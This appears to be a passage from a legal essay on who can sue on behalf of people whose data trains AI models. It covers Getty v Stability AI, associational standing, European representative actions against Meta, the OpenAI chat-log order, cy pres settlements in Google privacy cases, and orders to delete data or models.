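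The people who appear in the pictures have no such common price. In the hypothetical dataset of 100 million photographed people, one person might be recognisable outside an abortion clinic and another might be a blurred figure on a beach. A representative suing for damages on behalf of all of them could claim for each person only what the blurred person on the beach could prove, which is probably nothing.

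### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London for using millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty owned the copyright in some of the pictures and held others under exclusive licences from, by its estimate, more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors. When a copyright owner and an exclusive licensee can both sue over the same copying, English law normally requires both to take part, so that the defendant does not face the same claim twice. Adding all the contributors to the case was impractical, so a company run by one of them, the photographer Thomas Barwick, joined as their representative.

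In January 2025 the High Court refused to let the company represent the contributors, mainly because nobody could tell who was in the group. The judge's ruling (Smith, 2025) begins with the definition in the claimants' written case, which covered contributors whose copyright Stability had infringed. Only the trial could decide whether Stability had infringed anyone's copyright. If Stability won, the group would have no members, and every contributor could sue again. English courts reject such definitions because people would benefit from a win without being bound by a loss.

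As a fallback, the claimants proposed to define the group by whether Stability had used a contributor's pictures in training. That was a factual question that did not depend on who won the case, but nobody could answer it. Stability admitted using "at least some images" from Getty's websites but had not identified them. It had also filtered its data differently for different training runs, so the fact that a picture was on a Getty website did not prove that Stability had trained on it. The judge saw no way to establish that any particular photographer belonged to the group.

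At the last of the three hearings, the claimants offered to limit the group to contributors who had signed certain versions of Getty's contract. These people would have been easy to identify, and the judge wavered. But she refused because Stability had had no warning of the change and nobody had explained how the court would handle the contributors' claims at a trial due that June. She also noted that Barwick's company had no stake in the claim that Stable Diffusion produced copies in response to text prompts, since none of the 17 pictures behind that claim came from the company.

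The contributors' pictures came back into the case a month later under a different rule, 19.3. Smith had suggested that Getty might use this rule to sue without the contributors if it protected Stability from being sued again. Getty insisted that its contracts already prevented further claims, but at first declined to guarantee this. Freshfields' *Getty v Stability AI* (2025) reports that Getty then promised to cover Stability's damages and reasonable legal costs if any contributor under the specified licences brought a separate case, and that the court let Getty go ahead without the contributors.

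The solution was sensible, but it depended on Getty's position. Getty had its own right to sue over the same pictures, contracts that gave it control over many of the contributors' claims, and enough money to make the promise credible. People who appear in scraped photographs have no comparable company to represent them.

During the trial, Getty dropped its copyright claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The High Court therefore never had to work out which of the 50,000 contributors' pictures Stability had copied. It rejected the rest of Getty's copyright case in November 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's challenge to that ruling in the Court of Appeal in 2026.

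### When only the developer knows whose data it used

On the problem of identifying the group, Getty's side argued that Stability was the one that knew which pictures it had used, so it should not benefit from keeping quiet. They also argued that refusing a representative claim would be "tantamount to finding that infringement on a huge scale" could not go to court in England.

The reply is right about incentives, because the ruling benefits developers that publish nothing about their sources or delete their records after training.

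It is less convincing as an explanation of why this claim failed. Stability's records would presumably have listed links and image files rather than Getty's contributors. Someone would have had to compare them with Getty's catalogue, which Getty's own witness called practically impossible without significant resources. Getty was also slow to ask which of its pictures Stability had used. Its draft request for information covered how many, and Getty added only before the last hearing that it might need to know which ones.

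A clear definition of the group protects photographers as well as the developer. Those who cannot find out whether they are in the group cannot tell whether a defeat has ended their right to sue.

But a group can be clearly defined without a complete list of its members. In 1901 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let six growers sue the Duke of Bedford, who owned Covent Garden Market, over stalls that they said the law reserved for growers. They sued on behalf of everyone who grew fruit, flowers, vegetables, roots or herbs. Nobody could have listed all these people, who changed from year to year. The lack of a list didn't matter because anyone who asked for a stall could show whether they were a grower.

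The equivalent for a training set would be a way for people who come forward to check whether their pictures are in it. A developer with adequate records could run the check itself, under a court's supervision. If a developer had destroyed its records or refused to search them, the court could presume that it had used every picture in the sources it admits to scraping, unless the developer proved otherwise. This would include some people whose pictures a filter had removed, but it seems fairer than excluding everyone, because the developer decided what records to keep.

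### Disclosure, sampling and declarations

A court could order a developer to disclose its training records. This would help photographers, who can compare one image file with another, but it would do little for the 30 million strangers in the background of the hypothetical photographs, because the records don't name them. To avoid exposing the people in the dataset, the court might give the records to an independent expert who answers individual queries.

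Sampling would avoid checking everyone. Suppose a court picks 1,000 of Getty's 50,000 contributors at random and finds that the developer used pictures by 800 of them. It can then estimate that 40,000 contributors are affected, give or take roughly 1,200. That is accurate enough to set a total payment, but it doesn't show which 10,000 contributors should get nothing. Smith thought sampling might be part of a workable solution, but neither side had shown how to extend a sample's results to the whole group.

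A total based on a sample would fit more easily into the competition tribunal's procedure, where the award need not reflect what each person lost. The law firm Hausfeld's commentary *Prismall v Google* argues that it is time to reconsider extending that procedure to data protection and other fields. Then the patient with the bruised leg would no longer defeat everyone else's claim. Parliament would have to make this change, because judges cannot get the same result by reading rule 19.8 generously.

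Judges can already grant a declaration, which allows for more differences within a group because the court doesn't have to calculate anyone's loss. In 2024 the Court of Appeal let a representative claim continue on behalf of clients of a patent attorney firm that had allegedly taken undisclosed commissions. The court could decide whether the commissions were wrong in principle and leave what each client knew and lost for later. It did not matter how many clients would eventually benefit.

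In the photograph case, a court might declare that the developer needed people's consent before measuring their faces. Including the blurred figure on the beach would not reduce what anyone else could claim afterwards. Starting the action might also keep claims from expiring, since Lord Leggatt suggested in Lloyd that it could pause the time limit for everyone represented. People who learned about the dataset ten years later might then still be able to claim.

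The same people would also be bound if the developer won, and rule 19.8 does not require anyone to warn them. A judge could at least order the developer to email the 20 million people whose addresses it has and let them opt out.

A declaration also brings in no money, so a commercial funder has little reason to pay for a case seeking one. A funder that backs a losing case will probably have to pay the other side's costs. The case would need a backer with some other reason to bring it, such as a campaign group or one of the consumer associations that can sue under European law.

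## When associations and public authorities speak for others

Class representatives and English representative claimants may speak for others because they have the same complaint. In organisational representation, a body does not have to share the complaint of the people it speaks for, because its right to represent them comes from its membership, a statute or public office. A campaign group that sues over training data, for example, has usually suffered no wrong itself.

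Absent people lose one safeguard when an association speaks for them. A class representative who accepts a bad settlement is bound by it too, but the association's staff are not, so something else has to keep the association loyal to the people it represents.

### Associations in American courts

In American federal courts, a person has standing (the right to bring a matter before a court) only if they have an injury of their own that the defendant caused or will probably cause, and that the court can remedy. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977) set out the conditions under which an association can rely on its members' injuries instead. In that case, a commission that promoted Washington apples but did not grow them challenged North Carolina's ban on state quality grades on closed boxes of apples. The ban hurt Washington growers, whose grades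 were at least as strict as the federal ones. Some paid to blot out the grades on their boxes, and others lost customers.

The U.S. Supreme Court lets an association sue for its members on three conditions. At least one member must have suffered an injury that would let them sue on their own. The interests at stake must fit the association's purpose. Neither the claim nor the remedy may require individual members to take part. The last condition makes it easier to seek orders that help all members at once than to seek damages, which usually require proof of what each member lost. Congress can lift this condition, as the Court confirmed in *UFCWU v. Brown* (1996) when it let a union claim back pay for workers who had allegedly not received 60 days' warning of a plant closure.

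North Carolina objected that the commission was a state agency with no members. The Court looked at who controlled the commission. Only growers and dealers elected its 13 commissioners, served on it and paid for it, including the cost of the lawsuit. The Court did not think it mattered that their payments were compulsory. The commission's income also depended on the size of the apple crop, so it stood to lose money if the growers did.

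A privacy charity that claimed to speak for the 30 million strangers in the background of the photographs would fail this test, because those people neither elect its board nor fund its work. But if it recruited one of them who had a valid claim, it might be able to ask a court to order the whole dataset deleted.

In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), anti-abortion doctors and medical associations challenged the agency's looser rules for mifepristone, an abortion drug that none of them prescribed or used. The associations argued that the changes had forced them to spend money on studies, petitions and public education. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this way around the need for an injured member. It held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", because otherwise any group could challenge almost any policy by spending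 a dollar to oppose it.

The Court also rejected the argument that the associations must have standing because perhaps nobody else would. It doubted this and held that, even if it were true, some disputes belong in politics. That argument is nearly the whole case for letting someone speak for people who don't know they are affected. Politics is of limited use to the strangers in the photographs, who can vote but can't campaign about a dataset they have never heard of.

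Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but doubted that associations should be able to sue over their members' injuries at all. He objected that an association might seek an injunction when the injured member would rather have money, or keep fighting when the member would settle. He also objected that if the association loses, its members may still be free to bring the same claim themselves. That is unfair to the defendant, but it protects members who never knew about the first case, a protection that absent members of a class action do not have.

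### TransUnion and the unsent reports

Even when someone has the right to speak for a group, some of its members may have no claim that a federal court will hear. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals and wrongly marked some people as potential matches. Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that TransUnion had sent third parties the false information about only 1,853 of them.

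In 2021 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 people could recover damages for the false matches. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority accepted that sending out the reports had caused concrete harm, but found that the other 6,332 people had suffered none because the errors had stayed in TransUnion's files. Justice Thomas and the three liberal justices dissented, arguing that the 6,332 had been harmed too. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's objection that the Court had, for the first time, barred a specific class of people from bringing a lawsuit that Congress had allowed.

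Suppose the photograph model wrongly links 10,000 people to pictures of shoplifters, and shops have so far received 2,000 of those matches. Under this ruling, the other 8,000 people probably could not get damages in federal court, even though the errors about them could still be corrected before they cause harm. They might get an injunction if the harm were imminent enough, and state courts can set their own rules on standing.

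### State attorneys general

An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, can sue without an injured client. States can sue to protect the well-being of their residents, and consumer protection statutes often give the attorney general further powers. These suits have no class, so residents generally get no notice and no chance to opt out. Federal antitrust law is an exception, because it requires notice and lets residents exclude their claims when an attorney general seeks damages for them.

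California and other states are suing Meta, alleging that it designed its platforms to keep young people hooked and collected children's data without their parents' permission. Children in those states did not have to sign up for the case or even know about it. In August 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously refused to throw out the case and thousands of related lawsuits. Meta and TikTok had claimed immunity under Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what users post. Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026) reports Meta's calculation that the states were demanding more than $1.4 trillion. The trial was due to begin on 19 August.

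Attorneys general can also act without suing. After users made large numbers of sexualised images with xAI's chatbot Grok, 35 attorneys general wrote to the company demanding that it prevent such images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. A letter can put pressure on a company on behalf of people who have never used its product, but it cannot compel the company to comply.

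Most states elect their attorney general, so at least some of the people represented can vote for a replacement. But the vote is an imprecise check, because few people will choose an attorney general based on the candidates' views on training data. Children can't vote, and neither can people in other countries, whose data may make up much of a scraped dataset.

### Article 80 and the Representative Actions Directive

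European law relies less on members and elections to decide who can speak for others. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body that works on data protection to complain or sue for them. That doesn't help people who don't know there is anything to complain about. The article therefore also allows, but does not require, EU countries to let such a body act without anyone's authorisation. The body can then ask a court to stop a company's conduct, but it can't claim compensation without authorisation from the people concerned.

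The Representative Actions Directive, adopted in 2020, requires every EU country to let approved organisations, called qualified entities, sue over breaches of a long list of laws that protect consumers, including the GDPR. A qualified entity can seek an injunction without anyone's permission and without proving that anyone lost money. It can also seek compensation. Each country decides whether its own residents must opt in to a compensation claim or are included unless they opt out, but people who live elsewhere must always opt in.

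The directive protects consumers, while Article 80 protects anyone the data is about, so Article 80 is a better fit for someone who appears in another person's picture but has never used the service.

### The German case against Meta

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW used these powers in May 2025 to try to stop Meta's planned training on public posts. It sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order on 12 May. The court held a hearing on 22 May and refused the order the next day. The association's right to sue over the GDPR was not an obstacle, and it did not have to produce an injured user.

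Because this was an emergency case, the judges decided only what was more likely than not. They accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant suited to regional customs, and that it had no equally suitable alternative to using people's posts. The posts were already public and could be found through search engines. Users could keep Meta from using their posts by making them private or exercising their right to object, and the judges thought six weeks was long enough to decide.

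The judges found that users could foresee the training only for posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, the start date in Meta's first announcement. In their view, web scraping by other AI companies did not mean that people should have expected Meta to use their old posts. The judges allowed Meta to use older posts anyway, because users could still object.

As the judges acknowledged, that reasoning doesn't work for someone who appears in another person's account, because only the account holder can make the post private or object to its use. Accounts belonging to schools and nurseries offered no way to object, and adults might have posted photographs of other people's children. The judges still thought the intrusion fairly small, because Meta was removing some identifying details and information that appears only once in a huge dataset will probably not reappear in a model's answers. The second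 reason is reasonable for a language model, but it would not reassure the people in the photograph case, since a face-matching system is built to pick out individuals.

The judges also considered the GDPR's stricter rule on sensitive information, such as details of someone's health. The rule generally bans the use of such information, with an exception for what people have clearly made public about themselves. The judges accepted that this exception did not cover what users had posted about others, but held that the ban would take effect only after the person concerned had asked for the information to be removed. They based this on an earlier EU ruling about search engines and on the EU's ambition to lead in trustworthy AI, and said that the question might have to be referred to the EU's Court of Justice in a full trial.

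The strangers were therefore protected only if they made a request, which most of them would never know to do. The association could sue without their permission, but its lawsuit did not count as a request on their behalf, which defeats much of the purpose of letting it sue.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the decision convincing and consistent with the regulators' views. Pesch, a law professor, is far more critical in *AI hot mess* (2025). The night before the hearing, the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, had published a one-page statement that favoured the company and cited no provision of the GDPR. Pesch argues that the judges gave this statement too much weight. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who were there, one of them on the association's side.

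According to the same account, the Hamburg regulator told the court that he would start an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany. He dropped the plan on 27 May, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position, and Meta began training the same day. Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling* describes the court's ruling as final for the emergency case. Users kept their own claims, but the association's defeat apparently lost them the help of a regulator who had been ready to act.

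### Later actions in Europe

On 27 June 2025, a month after the training had begun, the Dutch foundation SOMI asked another German court to stop it. The court rejected the application in August because the matter was not urgent enough. SOMI nonetheless cites the ruling as support for its view that Meta broke the law, according to MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025). An association that wants an emergency order has to read the announcement, hire lawyers and file within roughly the same few weeks that users have to object.

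Claims for compensation allow more time. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reports that in February 2026 SOMI announced a German collective action seeking damages for users whose data Meta had used for AI training. Public reports up to early December 2026 give no ruling. In a Dutch privacy case against TikTok, MLex's *TikTok privacy case advances as Dutch court backs SOMI foundation* (2025) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirmed SOMI's standing and held that it could claim collectively for emotional and privacy harm. A lower court had thought that each person's harm needed individual assessment, the problem that also defeated the English claim against Google over iPhone tracking.

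The privacy group noyb, which is approved to bring such actions, threatened Meta with one in May 2025. It warned that an injunction could force Meta to delete an entire model if European data was mixed in with the rest of the training data. In November 2026, noyb still listed the action as "planned". It had meanwhile sued CRIF, a company that produces credit scores on most people in Austria. Users who want someone to challenge Meta's AI training cannot make noyb prioritize their case.

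### OpenAI and its users' conversations

Sometimes the company that holds absent people's data is the only party in court that speaks for them. News organisations, including The New York Times, are suing OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs, including conversations that users had deleted, because the logs might contain evidence.

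Two users tried to join the case to oppose the order. Judge Wang rejected the first request because it came from a company, which needed a lawyer to file it. She also rejected the second, and denied that she had created a "mass surveillance program" (Belanger, 2025, *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*).

The news organisations also asked for 120 million of the logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. The news organisations accepted, but in October 2025 OpenAI proposed to hand over only conversations that a keyword search had linked to the plaintiffs' articles, according to the National Law Review. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, Wang reasoned that even conversations that did not reproduce the articles could be relevant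 to OpenAI's fair use defence.

OpenAI fought the order partly on its users' behalf. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), it argued that the court had acknowledged that users' privacy concerns were sincere but then minimised them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls are tapped. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he also thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the existing limits on the use of evidence protected users adequately. The publishers then also asked for millions of deleted chats and for sanctions against OpenAI.

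Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the people concerned. It counted 20 million people, but the order covered 20 million conversations, and some users had probably written several.

OpenAI could plausibly speak for its users to some extent, because both had reasons to want less disclosure. But OpenAI would also benefit from withholding conversations that might help the publishers, so a judge has reason to be sceptical of its privacy arguments. When OpenAI offered 20 million logs, it was making a concession about other people's conversations. Stein later counted the 20 million limit among the protections for users, none of whom had agreed to it.

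OpenAI also had little incentive to make some arguments. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* points out that the problem might never have arisen if the company had collected less data and kept it for less time. A lawyer acting only for users could have made that argument and asked OpenAI to tell users about the dispute through their accounts. Even that lawyer might have overlooked people who appear only in someone else's conversation, such as a patient whose relative pasted a diagnosis into ChatGPT.

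It therefore seems sensible to let a defendant raise its users' objections, which the judge can assess on their merits, but not to treat the defendant's concessions as the users' own. If the parties want to negotiate how much of the users' privacy to give up, the users need their own representative in the negotiations, as the beneficiaries in Mullane had.

### Speaking for people who cannot dismiss you

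The main argument for letting an unelected body speak for others is that if the law required it to have their mandate, people who don't know about a decision would have nobody to speak for them. The body also asks a court to enforce rules that a legislature has already made, so it doesn't have to guess what people it has never met would want. And if its request for an injunction fails, those people can usually still sue for themselves. Climate associations use similar arguments when they claim to speak for people not yet born.

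Each of these points has limits. In a dispute about legitimate interests, people's wishes do matter. Keeping the right to sue is worth little to people who never learn they have a claim, and the Cologne case suggests that a failed lawsuit can weaken their position in other ways. A successful lawsuit can also affect people who disagree with the association. If noyb got a court to order Meta to delete its model, users who liked the model would lose it too.

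Meta has made the objection bluntly. In Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025), a spokesperson described noyb's threats as part of a campaign by "a vocal minority of activist groups". The complaint is odd, since nobody elected Meta to decide the matter either, and noyb's survey of German users suggests that the group's position isn't especially unusual. Still, a user who disagrees with noyb cannot vote out its leaders, whereas Washington's apple growers could replace their commissioners.

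Approval criteria are one partial substitute for dismissal. Under the directive, an organisation that wants to sue in other EU countries must have spent at least a year publicly protecting consumers. It must also be non-profit, be independent of businesses with a stake in the case, and publish information about its funding. Its home country must check at least every five years that it still qualifies. These criteria should exclude a group that the developer set up last month, but an honest organisation could meet them and still ask for the wrong thing. Two approved organisations could disagree about whether to accept money or insist on deletion.

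The directive requires organisations seeking compensation to disclose who funds the case, and judges must be able to reject funding that lets an investor steer it. Particle News' *Austrian-Backed Collective Action Filed in Hamburg Targeting Meta’s Off‑Platform Tracking* describes a German case that people can join for free, while the financier takes 9.5 percent of any winnings. A user who won €5,000, as one did in a separate German case against Meta, would give up only €475. But an investor paid this way gets nothing from an order to delete a photograph. Disclosure helps a judge spot this conflict of interest, though the people represented may never see it.

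Court supervision can address the merits of a particular claim. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal must approve anyone who wants to represent a class. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a legal academic, applied to sue Meta for about £3 billion on behalf of some 45 million Facebook users, or roughly £67 each. The tribunal refused at first and approved only a revised claim in February 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2024). This supervision does protect the people represented, but it is slow, and the trial is now due in 2028, according to MLex's *Meta loses UK appeal fight to cut ‘user damages’* (2026).

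An organisation's supervision should depend on what it can give away. In the photograph case, a group that asks a court to order the strangers' pictures deleted could reasonably start with official approval and disclosed funding, since most strangers would lose little if it failed. If the group wanted to accept a payment and let the developer keep the pictures, a judge should first examine the bargain and appoint someone to argue against it. Any stranger who hears about the case should be able to address the judge without hiring a lawyer.

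## Remedies for a group whose members cannot be found

If the strangers in the background of the photographs win their case, or the developer settles, the judge still has to find a way to help people whom nobody can locate. In several American privacy cases, the money has gone to charities under a doctrine called cy pres (from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible").

### What reaches someone who never hears of the case

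The usual remedy in a group lawsuit for money is to pay the members. If nobody has their addresses, members must file a claim to be paid, so those who never hear of the case get nothing, however large the fund is.

Under cy pres, the money goes to organisations whose work serves the group, on the theory that this is the next best thing to paying its members. A member who never hears of the case shares in whatever good those organisations do for the public.

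An order to delete data protects everyone in the file, including people who do not know it exists, but it does not compensate them for what the defendant has already done with the data. An order changing the defendant's conduct may also protect people who were never in the file, though usually for a fixed number of years and only if someone checks that the defendant complies.

Cy pres began in the law of trusts as a way to respect the wishes of people who had left money to charity. In 1974 a New York court applied it to a settlement too small to divide among a company's shareholders, and sent the money to an employee retirement plan. Judges can also give unclaimed money to the members who filed claims, to the government or, in exceptional cases, back to the defendant.

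Some early choices of charity were hard to defend. After a case about the price of motor racing souvenirs, for example, a court gave money to charities including the Make-a-Wish Foundation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, now requires a "substantial nexus" between the recipients and the class. The award must address the aims of the lawsuit, be directed at the class and be reasonably certain to benefit its members.

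### Google Street View

In 2007 Google began sending cars to photograph streets for Street View. The cars also recorded data from nearby Wi-Fi networks. In 2010 Google revealed that the cars had picked up emails, passwords and documents from unencrypted networks, and apologised. People whose data the cars might have captured sued on behalf of a class of about 60 million.

Google disputed that even the 18 named plaintiffs had standing. According to Judge Bridget Bade (2021) in *In re Google Inc. Street View Electronic Communications Litigation*, the plaintiffs gave a court-appointed expert their email addresses and details of their equipment so that their standing could be checked. The expert turned Google's recordings into a searchable database and wrote software to search it for this information. This took three years, and the report was apparently still inconclusive.

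Anyone else claiming money would have had to show that they had an unencrypted network and were sending something of substance in the fraction of a second when a Google car passed within range. The only proof was in Google's recordings, so finding the victims would have meant searching through their messages again.

The 2018 settlement created a fund of $13 million, or about 22 cents per member. The lawyers' 25 percent reduced that to about 16 cents, ignoring smaller costs. All of the remaining money went to nine groups that promised to spend it on internet privacy. Google also had to destroy the intercepted data within 45 days of final approval and could not collect more without notice and consent for five years. Google had already agreed to much of this in 2013 with the attorneys general of 38 states and the District of Columbia, but the settlement lasted longer and required Google to publish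 more advice on encryption.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed the settlement in December 2021. I think destroying the data was the most useful part for people who never heard of the case. But anyone who had left the class to sue separately would then lose the only evidence that Google had intercepted their messages.

### Google Location History

The second case concerned people who had switched off a phone setting called Location History, believing that this would stop Google from storing their movements. They alleged that Google kept storing this data. The class had about 247.7 million members, roughly three-quarters of the US population. Google admitted no liability but agreed to change some practices and pay $62 million, or 25 cents per member. The lawyers received 7.5 cents of that, 21 non-profit organisations received about 17 cents, and the members received nothing.

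In *In re Google Location History Litigation* (2026), three class members objected to a settlement that funded privacy work instead of paying the class. The Ninth Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 26 August 2026. Judge Richard Clifton reasoned that a few cents each was too little to distribute, as the court had found in Street View. Google had given evidence that it could not work out who was in the class, since one person may have several accounts and several people may share one, and the objectors had proposed no way to check claims. They expected about 1.5 percent of members to claim, which would have meant just under $17 each before any costs. Clifton pointed out that the other 98.5 percent would get nothing and that money spent on processing claims would help only the firms that process them, while privacy work would at least help those members indirectly.

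Judge Danielle Forrest dissented, arguing that cy pres is a last resort and that nobody had tried to pay the members first. She thought phone users might know, or be able to find out, how they had set Location History, and that a sworn statement might be enough to support a claim, backed by the usual checks for fraud. She also objected that the court had never defined how small a payment must be before it is not worth making, asking whether the threshold was five cents, twenty-five cents or a dollar.

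The settlement administrator had estimated the cost of handling claims at three claims rates. Subtracting each estimate from the $42.64 million that went to the organisations gives the following payments.

| Share of members who claim | Claimants | Cost of handling claims | Left to pay out | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.5 million | $1.9 million | $40.7 million | $16.45 |
| 3 percent | 7.4 million | $4.0 million | $38.6 million | $5.20 |
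| 7 percent | 17.3 million | $8.2 million | $34.4 million | $1.99 |

Forrest seems right that paying some members was feasible. The majority's worry about false claims is also weaker than it looks, because the class had nearly as many members as the country has adults, so an adult picked at random would probably have belonged to it. In Street View, by contrast, claimants would have been guessing that they belonged to the class, and most would have been wrong.

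But the table also supports Clifton, since in every row at least 93 percent of the class gets nothing. The dissent offers more to people who hear about a case and fill in a form, while the majority's approach offers a little to everyone, if the organisations do their work well. The majority's approach is better for the 30 million strangers in the photographs, who could almost never file a valid claim.

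### What members give up

But members also give up their claims in exchange for a cy pres settlement. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Settlement Approval* (2024) quotes the release in the Location History case, which covered "unknown claims" about Google's collection, use or disclosure of members' locations, including claims that parents could have brought for their children. The notice, mostly online advertising, reached an estimated 80 percent of the class. Only nine of the 247.7 million members opted out. The judge, Edward Davila, called the reaction "overwhelmingly positive", but so few opt-outs are better evidence that hardly anyone gave the settlement any attention.

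Bade wrote the Street View opinion upholding the settlement because precedent required that result, but she added a separate opinion questioning settlements that pay privacy groups instead of class members. She argued that people who opt out of such a settlement do better than those who stay, because both get the same general benefit from the privacy groups' work but those who opt out also keep their right to sue. This argument is hard to answer, since a benefit that goes to the public at large cannot be what a particular member receives in exchange for a claim.

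In the Location History case, the lawyers received $18.6 million, or 30 percent of the fund, although 25 percent is the usual starting point in that court. Judge Davila considered this fair after five years of risky litigation. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented the objectors, argues in *In re Google Location History Litigation* that lawyers whose clients get nothing should get nothing too. That rule would discourage lawyers from taking cases in which deletion is the best available result. It would be more sensible to reduce the fee when members could have been paid and nobody tried. The Street View opinion allows judges to cut fees when lawyers neglect direct benefits to the class.

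The recipients may also be close to one of the parties. The objectors complained that lawyers in the case had studied at some of the universities receiving money and had worked with the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Google already funded some recipients, so it might have used the settlement to replace its own donations. Davila replied that Google had promised to pay this money in addition to its usual donations and could not control how it was spent. He had read every proposal and changed some of the amounts, and the recipients had to report every six months.

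Having attended Yale is a weak conflict of interest. A much more serious one arose in *Lane v. Facebook* (2012), where the Ninth Circuit allowed about $6.5 million from a privacy settlement to go to a new charity. One of the charity's three directors was Facebook's director of public policy. The court has also declined to adopt a stricter test, proposed by the American Law Institute, of whether a party's earlier ties to a recipient raise substantial doubts about the choice.

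Defenders of cy pres have a good reply based on deterrence. If the money can't reach the members and nobody else may have it, a company that slightly harms a great many people and keeps poor records of who they are pays nothing. The class's claims may also be weak. Davila thought Google might well have won the Location History case, which would have left the class with no money and no changes.

Those changes had some benefit for people who had never heard of the case. For at least three years, Google had to delete new users' stored locations automatically within 18 months, unless the users chose otherwise. It also had to email users every year, and could not try to re-identify people in location data after removing their identities.

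None of this explains why the members should lose their claims for damages. Bade suggested certifying a class only for an order changing the defendant's conduct, paying no charities and leaving everyone free to sue for money. The Ninth Circuit had approved a settlement of this kind with Facebook in 2020. A defendant will offer less for such a deal because members can still sue it for damages. I would still accept the smaller offer on behalf of people who cannot be told what they are giving up.

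If a payment is part of the deal, the court could at least keep each group's share separate. Suppose the developer in the photograph case pays $25 million, or 25 cents for each of the 100 million people. It could credit $5 million to the accounts of the 20 million people it can email. The remaining $20 million should go to work that helps the 80 million it cannot contact. Dividing the whole fund among the people it can email would give them $1.25 each, but $1 of that would belong to the others.

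### What *Frank v. Gaos* left undecided

The US Supreme Court has once agreed to decide whether a settlement that pays charities and gives class members no direct relief can be "fair, reasonable, and adequate", but it did not rule on the question. The case, *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), concerned an $8.5 million settlement over claims that Google had passed users' search terms to other websites. The class had about 129 million members, so the fund came to less than 7 cents each, or about 4 cents after costs. Six organisations received the money.

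The Supreme Court did not answer the question and sent the case back because it was unclear whether any of the plaintiffs had standing. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that payments to charities are not relief for absent class members and that the settlement should not have been approved.

Several questions remain open. Daily Journal's *Dissent warns Google privacy settlement stretches cy pres too far* (2026) lists those Chief Justice John Roberts raised in 2013, including when courts should use cy pres at all, how they should judge its fairness, and how closely a recipient's work must match the interests of the class. The privacy group EPIC received money in both the Street View and Location History cases. Its *Frank v. Gaos* describes the question before the Court as one about settlements "without any meaningful change in business practices". That question is narrower and would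 not clearly cover either case, since both settlements required Google to change something.

The Location History case may give the Court another chance. Theodore Frank, who brought the 2019 case and represented the objectors in this one, said on 31 August that he would ask for review, according to Daily Journal's *Google privacy settlement objector plans Supreme Court appeal* (2026). The ordinary deadline was 24 November, 90 days after the ruling, but an extension or a request for the appeals court to rehear the case would have moved it. News coverage up to early December 2026 did not report a petition. The case is unlikely to resolve the constitutional objection that judges have no power to hand out grants and supervise them for years, because Frank's clients did not raise it in the trial court.

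### Deleting the data or the model

A fund that is too small to divide among the members of a group may still be large enough to pay for changing a product. If retraining the face-matching model without the strangers' faces cost $10 million, that would be 10 cents for each person in the dataset, and an order to retrain it would cover all of them. The developer could comply without identifying the strangers, by removing every picture that shows more than one face or by blurring everyone except the account holder.

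Deleting only the dataset is the more common remedy. Anthropic agreed in Bartz to destroy its pirated books, but not the models it had trained. Deletion stops a developer from training its next model on the same files, but the developer keeps the current model and whatever it has learned.

Such orders also work only if the company obeys them. In 2022 the French data protection authority ordered Clearview AI to delete its data on people in France and fined it €20 million. The following year the authority imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

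American regulators have sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the face data of users who had not expressly agreed, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 a federal court approved a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose subsidiary Kurbo had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The European Data Protection Board accepted in a 2024 opinion that regulators may order a developer to erase a model if lesser measures would not be enough.

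Both American orders came from agreements, so they don't establish what a judge would impose on a developer that contested the case. Neither required retraining. A company that loses a model can train a replacement on data it is allowed to use, or drop the product. Losing a small face recognition system may be bearable, but a judge would hesitate to destroy a general-purpose model with millions of users because part of its training data was unlawful.

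Deletion can also harm some of the people it is meant to protect. If the strangers' pictures were more varied than the account holders', a model trained without them might make more mistakes about people who look like the strangers. Someone at risk of a wrongful match would probably care more about limits on how customers use the model than about deletion.

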